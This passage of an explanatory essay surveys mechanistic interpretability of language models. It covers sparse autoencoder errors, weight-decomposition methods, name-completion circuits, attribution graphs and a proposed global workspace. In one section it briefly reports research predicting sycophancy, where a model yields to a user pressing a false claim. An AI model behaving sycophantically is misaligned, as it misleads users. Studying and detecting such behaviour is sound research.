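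The penalty also guarantees some error. Suppose S is the sum of the latents and x contains a single feature with strength a along a direction of length 1. The best value for its latent is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed with strength 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.08 is lost. Designs that keep a fixed number of the largest latents avoid this shrinkage, but they still drop weak features when many stronger ones are present.

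Researchers can make the total exact by adding the missing part, x − x̂, back into their account of the model as an "error node", but this node contains everything the autoencoder failed to explain. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Joshua Engels and colleagues could predict much of this error with a linear function of the original activations. Random noise would not be predictable, so the autoencoders are missing something systematic, which a better method might recover.

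### The cost of using the reconstruction

The two best-known tests of running a model on reconstructed activations x̂ instead of the original activations x are from 2024, and Sharkey and colleagues report both. When Leo Gao and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found that reconstructions lowered GPT-2 small's performance by 10% when they trained the autoencoder on text for a particular task, and by 40% when they trained it on general text.

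Newer scores are far higher. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists autoencoders with 98.2% to 99.7% of the loss recovered. But they use about 980 to 1,990 active latents per activation vector on average, so a complete description of a single vector would be very long.

The same gap can also look small when measured as loss recovered and large when measured as equivalent computing power. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained has a loss of 2.71, and it had reached 2.84 after 27% of its training. Suppose an autoencoder raised the model's loss by 0.13, to 2.84, and deleting the activations would raise it by 6.5, an invented figure. The autoencoder would then recover 98% of the loss but 27% of the computing power. We therefore can't tell from the recent percentages how far autoencoders have improved since the GPT-4 experiment.

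### Different dictionaries, different features

Features would work better as the equivalent of machine instructions if there were one correct list of them. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

Earlier researchers noticed that features split as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary might have one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one has separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. If features only split, the small dictionary would be a coarse version of the large one, and researchers could pick whichever resolution suited their question.

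Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. Adding a latent whose direction differed from every direction in the small dictionary tended to improve reconstruction, so the small dictionary had been missing something. Adding a latent similar to an existing one tended to make reconstruction worse because it duplicated information, so these latents had to replace their counterparts. By adding the new latents and swapping the similar ones, the researchers could turn a dictionary of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288, with reconstruction improving on average at each stage.

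Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, so they were combinations of those latents rather than pieces of a single one. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination and use only one at a time. The second dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that a blue square and a blue circle share a colour.

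Leask and colleagues took such combinations apart by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of these parts resembled latents from smaller dictionaries, so larger dictionaries do not necessarily get closer to the basic units. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

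A good reconstruction score doesn't determine which dictionary to use either. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an autoencoder with a training budget of 5 million recovered 99.5% of the loss, and one with a budget of 500 million recovered 99.7%. As the paper's subtitle puts it, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Méloux and colleagues found this problem in tiny networks, where many explanations passed the same test.

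Sharkey and colleagues note that people disagree about whether splitting is a problem. Splitting matters little for detecting whether a model is representing anything to do with base64, but it matters more for drawing a circuit, because the number of nodes and the connections between them change with the dictionary.

### Features that lie on curves

Using an autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single direction, with more or less of it present, but some features don't fit. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found a group of latents in GPT-2 that reconstructs the days of the week as a circle, where Monday is next to Sunday and "three days later" is a turn of three-sevenths. A dictionary with a separate latent for each day can identify the day correctly, but you can't see the order from a list of those latents. You have to study how their directions are arranged relative to each other.

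A circular feature causes a further problem, because a dictionary can keep adding latents to cover it without capturing any new features. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder places n directions evenly around it and uses the nearest one. The largest error is then sin(π/n), which is 0.43 with 7 latents, 0.22 with 14 and 0.03 with 100. Reconstruction improves, and each new latent may look meaningful because it responds to a narrow range of the circle, but the network still has only one circular feature. Mathematicians call such curved shapes manifolds, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) study this problem.

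Sharkey and colleagues regard the original claim that all features are one-dimensional as refuted. Its replacement says that a network combines concepts by adding their vectors and represents a concept's intensity by the length of its vector. They add that for some models this is not true of every concept. The success of linear probes, and of steering models by adding vectors, supports the weaker claim that it is true of many. "Directions and simple functions" therefore needs at least an amendment to allow for features that form a shape across a small group of directions.

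### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders describe a computation's inputs and outputs, but the weights perform the computation. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), activation methods can answer the question "what fired and what did it do?" Other methods split the weights into pieces, in the hope that each piece is one mechanism.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Altering those weights should change the output on text that requires the fact, but deleting them should leave the output on other text unchanged.

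APD treats all the network's weights as one long vector and learns a set of vectors that add up to it. For each input, it estimates from gradients how much each vector contributed to the output, keeps the k largest contributors and runs the network with only those. Training pushes this reduced network to match the original output and penalizes vectors that involve more directions or layers than necessary. But each vector takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the user has to guess k in advance.

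Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. In their method, SPD, each piece belongs to one weight matrix and has the form u vᵀ. It measures how far its input points along v and writes that amount along u. In the example with features A, B and C, the matrix that stores the features has their three directions as its columns:

W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0.87, −0.87]

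W splits naturally into three pieces, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. If only A is present, the pieces for B and C add nothing to the output, so deleting them doesn't change it. The method can handle superposition because it can split W into more pieces than W has rows, in this case three pieces for two rows.

To find such pieces without knowing them beforehand, SPD trains an auxiliary network that gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. It then multiplies the piece by

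m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength, and a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and nothing. Training keeps the output close to the original while making the importances as small as possible.

The random strengths matter because two pieces might cancel. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, switching both off changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant in a simple deletion test. But switching off only one changes the score by 5, so SPD counts both as important.

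On a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD used five of its 20 available pieces, and these matched the five columns of the weight matrix almost perfectly. APD and SPD gave different results on another toy network, which uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. Both found 100 pieces in the matrix that leads into the neurons. In the matrix that leads out, APD found about one piece per function, while SPD found a single block that works as a whole. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe APD was wrong because k was badly chosen, but they had not known beforehand which answer to expect, even though the network was built for a known task.

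### A whole language model in pieces

The 67-million-parameter model is the largest that Bushnaq and colleagues have decomposed as a whole, except for its token tables. About 28 million of its parameters lie outside those tables. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), changes SPD in two main ways.

VPD adds an adversary that searches for the strengths of the unimportant pieces that damage the output most, and it trains the decomposition to withstand these as well as random strengths. It also adds an extra penalty for pieces that are important on many tokens, because a single piece can end up doing two unrelated jobs. The penalty is the piece's total importance n multiplied by log₂(1 + n). A piece that does two jobs, each on 100 tokens, has a penalty of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, while splitting the jobs between two pieces lowers the total to 2 × 100 × log₂(101),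 or about 1,332.

The method split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces that were in use, of which an average of 205 matter at each token position. Many have a clear role, such as one that responds to "and", "or" and "but". The effect on the model's loss depends on what happens to the pieces that supposedly don't matter:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
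|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

At a loss of 2.94, the model gives the right token about 21% less probability, on geometric average, than the original does. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the GPT-4 autoencoder recovered about 10% of training compute while replacing a single layer, whereas VPD decomposes nearly the whole model. They caution that this comparison assumes the two models were trained with about the same compute efficiency.

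The adversary does much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. On the usual definition, a model that rated all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely would score at most 10.8. The adversary could alter only pieces marked as unimportant, so altering the wrong combination of them can still ruin the model's predictions.

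A small case shows how much the choice of test matters. When the researchers switched off all the other pieces, 14 were enough to predict a closing angle bracket in one mathematical text, but they failed completely when the adversary set the strengths of the others.

The strict test seems to prevent splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. With transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP block, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. VPD can't replace a general piece with many narrow ones, because on most inputs the spare ones would come on at random strengths and make the output too large. With each method's standard training, VPD also lost less accuracy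 than transcoders for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same goal.

To test whether they could control the model's behavior, the researchers rewrote one piece so that the model would complete every emoticon with a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. A conventional fine-tuning method did better when trained on 947 examples, and the researchers say they picked a task that suited their method.

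### Attempts on larger models

Decomposing every matrix takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the amount needed by looking only for the pieces that process a chosen set of texts.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They argue that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone don't determine which is right. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), therefore trains a sparse autoencoder and the weight pieces together. Each piece switches on with one of the autoencoder's features. ASPD also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, instead of relying on their effects on the model's final output.

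Cao and colleagues tested whether the pieces had a recognisable role by showing a language-model judge four texts on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. On Qwen-3-8B, the judge succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. On a matrix from the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 62% and 20%. Removing the ASPD pieces tied to a particular feature of Qwen-3-8B was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, while the VPD pieces did no better than random ones.

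These results suggest that VPD does not yet transfer to larger models, at least when applied to one matrix at a time. But the main tests measure whether pieces are readable and editable, not how well the model still predicts text. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects. That requirement kept VPD from splitting features. Each ASPD piece shares its on-off switch with a sparse autoencoder latent, so the number of pieces may again depend on dictionary size.

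ASPD used 442,368 pieces for all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. It recovered many known parts of the circuit for indirect object identification, the name-completion task, but some pieces were coarser than expected. For example, one head had a piece for "a token that follows a name", but the researchers had hoped for a piece that specified which name.

### Leaks in the network or in the tools

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the tools. A transcoder is wider than the block it imitates and often has a different non-linear function, so it can learn computations that the block could not perform. Its features may then describe the transcoder better than the model. Pieces of the original weights, by contrast, always form a network of the original design. The steady number of VPD pieces supports this argument by suggesting that at least some feature splitting comes from the method.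 The predictable errors that Engels and colleagues found also support it, since a better tool could presumably capture them. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect to improve VPD, for example with a better network for predicting importance.

Other evidence suggests that the leaks come from the network itself. GPT-2 itself represents the days of the week in a circle, and a tool that looks for single directions only makes the circle harder to see. If superposition is real, the interference between features is real too. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits VPD counts as inactive "really are *somewhat* involved" in computing the output. They still think a short description that drops those circuits is worth having, because the omission matters only in very rare cases.

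Their figures suggest that the omission matters more often than that, at least with the present method. The pieces add up to almost exactly the original model, with a loss of 2.72, so VPD introduces little error when it splits the weights. Most of the error comes from removing the pieces marked as unimportant. Leaving those pieces on at random strengths gives a loss of 2.84, compared with 2.94 when they are switched off, so together they carry information that the model uses on ordinary text. The importance network may be wrongly marking some pieces as unimportant, which would be a fault in the tool. Or the model may depend on many contributions that are each too small to list, in which case a better importance network would help only by listing more pieces.

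Better tools could help separate the two explanations. If the leak is in the tools, better ones should bring the loss closer to the original model's without using more pieces per token. If it is in the network, every gain in accuracy will need a longer description. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training a version of VPD that can produce descriptions of any length, from a few important pieces to all of them, which would let researchers measure the trade-off between length and accuracy. On present evidence, a description of a language model in terms of directions and simple functions on them is almost exact only when it includes thousands of pieces.

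## From features to behaviour in language models

Nobody can follow thousands of pieces for every token, so people studying a language model usually use more abstract descriptions. They might describe a circuit of a few dozen attention heads, a three-step algorithm, or a broad state such as "checking the answer". Each description leaves out most of what the network computes but may still predict its behaviour reliably.

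### The circuit that chooses a name

In the name-completion task, GPT-2 small should continue "Ana and Tom went home. Tom handed the keys to" with "Ana". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They proposed that the model finds the names in the text, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains.

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on a sentence like the one above, but replaced the activation a head sent along one route, such as directly to the output, with that head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names. If this shrank the right name's lead over the wrong one, the route mattered. They then looked for earlier heads that affected the ones they had just found, and ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads in seven classes.

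| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "Tom", attend to the first "Tom" and record where it is |
| Previous token heads | Copy the identity of the first "Tom" to the position after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "Tom", use that copy to find the first "Tom" and record where it is |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry this information to the end of the text and turn the name movers' attention away from "Tom" |
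| Name mover heads | Attend to "Ana" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Ana" to the output if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "Tom", and to a lesser extent the name itself. Similarly, a program can pass on a memory address instead of the value stored there. The induction heads supply a location here, whereas in the "Tamsin Orrell" example an induction head copied the next word. A label that fits a head on one task may therefore be wrong on another.

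On 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit lead of 3.56 over the wrong name. The circuit alone gave a lead of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Miller and colleagues later found that this percentage depends on the method used to remove the rest of the model.

The algorithm also predicted that if the model discards names that occur twice, it should make more mistakes when an added sentence repeats "Ana" as well. Wang and colleagues added such a sentence to the test texts, and the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "Tom" instead, the share was only 0.4%. But when both names occur twice, the algorithm would discard both and leave no name to choose, yet the model still chose correctly more than three-quarters of the time. Explaining that requires looking at the heads again. The S-inhibition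 heads also attended to the second "Ana", which the original analysis had not covered.

### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to stop working. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect backups. Four of them closely resemble name movers. The others normally do something different, such as attending equally to both names.

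Such self-repair makes the circuit description leaky. Saying that the name movers supply the answer describes an ordinary run well, but it gives the wrong prediction when researchers remove those heads. A backup head also can't be described by a fixed role, because what it does depends on whether other heads are working.

Adding the backups to the circuit did not close the leak. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the whole model M, then compared the average leads F:

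|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

If the circuit contains everything relevant, this difference should stay small for any set of heads K. It stayed small when the researchers used random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they chose heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the heads in most of the sets had in common.

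A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, while the 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46. However, the simpler circuit's incompleteness was easier to show. Judging the two circuits only by how well they reproduce the model's output would therefore favour the one with more missing parts.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they left the question open. Self-repair makes the algorithm more robust than the circuit, and "output the name that remains" still described the model well after the name movers were removed. Similarly, chip designers add spare parts so that a hardware fault doesn't affect the software. But surviving damage doesn't prove that the model follows the three steps, because many other procedures would also produce the right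 name.

### Attribution graphs

Since attention heads often have several jobs, researchers have also built circuits from features. This runs into a difficulty in the MLP blocks, where a feature's effect on the output depends on which others are present. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid it by replacing the blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

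aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ contains the features' activations, and ŷˡ approximates the MLP block's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training makes ŷˡ close to the real output and penalizes active features, so only about a hundred are active at each token position.

A replacement model swaps all the MLP blocks for these imitations and keeps the original attention heads. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features. With it, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than predicting ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement model approximates the original poorly. Each layer's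 errors change the input to the next layer, so they can build up.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add error nodes for whatever the transcoder missed, and fix the attention shares and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local model's outputs then match the original's exactly, even if the features explain very little.

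Fixing these values makes the effect of one feature on another linear. If feature s has activation a and a connection of weight w to feature t, it contributes a × w to t's input. The attribution graph shows these contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. A short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then group similar features by hand.

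Two scores describe how much of a graph consists of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than errors, weighted by the node's influence. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from errors, and those features get 75% of theirs from tokens and 25% from errors. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The completeness score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 78%. Completeness is higher because it counts the output's input from features as explained, even though part of those features' own input comes from errors.

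Neither score measures what the graphs miss by holding attention fixed. A graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention. Such a graph would also miss much of the name-completion circuit. It could show the name movers copying "Ana", but not how the S-inhibition heads had turned the name movers' attention away from "Tom".

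### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

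The graph shows two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the first, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. These two groups together activate features that promote "Austin". The second route is more direct and operates alongside the first.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce words that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if the answer depends on an intermediate variable for the state. Substituting some places that are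 not US states required a stronger intervention, so the variable was harder to set to some values than to others.

The swap is much better evidence than the graph alone because it changes the real model, and because Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups of features before seeing the results. They give most weight to the changes in output because the method guarantees some of the changes in features. The method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that point must agree with the graph.

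Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that cover only a small part of the mechanisms involved. A graph can be accurate but too complicated to teach anyone much, so this figure isn't an error rate. Still, we can't infer much from the Dallas result about how well a typical prompt can be explained. A mechanism can also appear on some inputs and not others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, it sometimes activates features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or the transcoder had missed the features.

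### Right answers by another mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a block's outputs without computing them in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features, two for each place in the input. Olah then made a single input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training examples. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this whole input and produces the entire answer, though the absolute-value network has no such feature. Using one active feature instead of three lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty.

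Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new feature has the value 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 5 and adds it to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input it produces (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the network produces (0.9, 1, 1), but the new feature on its own produces (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Someone tracing the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

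Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At the repeated input, the network's table has 1 for each input's effect on its own output and 0 elsewhere, while the invented feature gives 2 in all nine places. Olah added a penalty for the difference to the transcoder's training:

‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

This removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Calculating the full tables would require too much computation in practice, so the method compares their effects on random vectors.

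Matching Jacobians may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder can match the slopes with features that are steep but barely active, which defeats the purpose of the penalty. Superposition is another problem. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, a slight change in the input also produces small effects from other features that share those neurons. A perfect match would copy this interference too, so Olah does not recommend one. He describes all of this as very preliminary.

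He also points out that there is a limit to how much the mechanisms can differ, because a transcoder has to reproduce the output of every MLP block. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. Researchers can guard against the remaining differences by testing each claim on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did by swapping Texas for California.

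### One algorithm, changing heads

Even if circuits depend on so many details, an algorithm might be stable when the parts that carry it out are not. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looks for this stability in copies of the Pythia models saved throughout their training on 300 billion tokens.

In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the name-completion task stayed roughly the same. Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm at the end of training, divided it into three steps, and tested how much each step mattered in copies of the model saved earlier in training. They scored each step by dividing the effect of disrupting the heads assigned to it by the effect of disrupting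 every head that could contribute to it. For example, if disrupting the S-inhibition heads reduced the right name's lead by 1.2 and disrupting all the earlier heads reduced it by 2, the score would be 60%.

After the circuit formed, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A description in terms of steps therefore stayed useful longer than one that named particular heads.

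But a score of 50% means that half of the measured effect comes through heads that are not part of the step. The models also differ in detail. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model lacks the duplicate token heads found in larger models. Some Pythia heads help by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas their counterparts in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right one. These differences fit the low similarity Sun and Toneva measured between the two families.

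The interventions show that the steps matter causally. They don't show closure, because nobody tested whether the value passed between two steps contains everything the next step depends on. Tigges and colleagues traced an algorithm over training for only one task, in one family of models, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### States that predict the next state

Closure is the starting point for Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*. Their method, RET, tries to learn quantities that describe a language model as temperature and pressure describe a gas. Let x_t be the activations at a middle layer for every token up to t, and let z_t be a summary of them in 128 numbers. The summary is approximately closed if

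I(z_{t+1} ; z_t, x_t) ≈ I(z_{t+1} ; z_t)

where I again stands for mutual information. One network computes the summary, and another learns to predict the next summary from it. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the next summary, as computed by a slowly updated copy of the first network.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu treat the model as deterministic, so the full activations determine the next summary exactly, and any error in predicting it from the current summary is a leak. On every combination of model and dataset they tried, RET's summaries predicted their own future values better than the raw activations, simpler compressed versions, or sparse autoencoder features predicted theirs.

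This is the most direct test of closure in a language model considered here, but it favoured RET, whose training rewards this kind of prediction. Quantities that change slowly are also easy to predict. Today's season, for example, predicts tomorrow's almost perfectly but is little help in predicting the weather. The high scores therefore show approximate closure, but the summaries may still miss what matters about the computation.

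Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this separately by recording OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B while it solved mathematics problems. They sorted the summaries into 64 clusters and then 12 larger groups, which a language model named from sample text. The groups corresponded to phases such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking results. Other language models rated how well the sequence of groups matched a description of the written reasoning. RET averaged 5.74 out of 10 on 100 responses, against 3.52 for ordinary sparse autoencoder features and 4.86 for those trained to change slowly.

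They also used the summaries to predict sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user who keeps insisting on a false claim or pressing it to drop a defensible position. From the first 5–10% of a response, ordinary RET predicted the outcome better than chance, but a version that had also learned from labelled examples of sycophancy beat it and every other alternative tested. A state can therefore be good at predicting itself even when a behaviour that people care about is hard to predict from it. These predictions are correlational and don't show that the state causes the behaviour.

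The steering experiments test whether the model's internal states cause its behaviour. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one at a time. It used the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead when the researchers pushed its activations towards a state labelled "known formula retrieval". Pushing towards a state for resolving ambiguity produced the expected behaviour on 30 of 33 prompts, while steering with sparse autoencoder features produced it on 20.

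When the sum went up to 61, however, the model used the formula whatever the researchers did. The state's label does not indicate which prompts will allow a change of method. A stricter test of closure under intervention would put the model into a state and compare each later step with the predictor's forecast.

### A shared workspace

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) reports a different kind of high level, a small set of representations that many parts of a model can use. The paper compares these with the thoughts that people can describe and reason about, as opposed to processes such as adjusting posture. The comparison draws on a neuroscientific theory that the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once.

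In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use Jacobians in another way to look for this information. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and later positions, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The "spider" direction, for example, represents a general tendency to produce that word, now or later. Usually, at most about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at one position, and the combinations they can form are called the J-space.

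One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-space contained "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this one, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Every swap should have changed the answer, so swaps that make no difference can't inflate this score, as they can with IIA.

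The "ant" direction might have changed the answer only because it already partly encoded "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which supports the two-step account.

They then tested whether different operations could use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent accordingly. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the method may have found the wrong directions for them. This shared format works much better for some kinds of content than others, unlike a processor's register,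 where instructions work for every value it can hold.

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, yet it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues separately estimated how the model represents each intermediate concept and divided that estimate into a J-space part and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the J-space values at their original levels, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.

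That last result supports a causal role for the J-space, but it also counts against treating the J-space as a closed level. A change outside the J-space could alter its later contents, and most of the remainder's effect reached the answer this way. The experiments on line lengths suggest that this failure of closure also matters in ordinary runs, not just after a swap, which puts the model in a state it may never reach by itself. When a model continues a text with lines of equal length, it tracks how many characters it has used, but no count appears in the J-space. If the prompt includes a question about the length of a line, the count does appear, but the J-space alone does not show where it came from.

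These experiments also show that finding a concept in the activations isn't enough to establish that the model uses that representation for a given task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. The same replacement had no effect when the model continued the passage, and it still wrote fluent Spanish.

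The workspace describes some of what the model does. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide enough range of layers, reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step to nearly zero. It changed relatively few predictions on ordinary text and hardly affected tasks such as classifying sentiment. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so the real workspace, if there is one, may be larger. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison with the brain, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication.

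### Working from the top down

Some critics would start with these broad states and stop studying circuits. In AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that language models are complex systems, in which many weak interactions produce patterns that are hard to see in the parts. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain a person's behaviour in terms of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many of a model's neurons and strengthens or weakens those patterns to change its behaviour.

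Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of mechanistic interpretability. A DeepMind team spent months studying one behaviour of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Because a model's weights can take up terabytes, Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could reduce them to an explanation short enough to keep in mind.

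That last argument also counts against high-level descriptions. A sequence of 12 phases compresses a model far more than a circuit does, so it is likely to leave out the unusual cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. RET needed labelled examples before its summaries gave a strong signal of sycophancy, and such examples may not exist for a danger that nobody has yet observed.

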